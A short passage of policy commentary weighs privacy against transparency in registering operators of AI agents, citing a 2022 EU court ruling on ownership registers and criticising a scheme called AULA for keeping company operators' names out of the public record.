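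The privacy objection is strongest when the operator is an individual, because someone who runs an agent from home might have to publish their home address. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of company owners, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. AULA goes further and leaves names out of the public record. That seems too secretive when the operator is a company that decides who gets a job interview.
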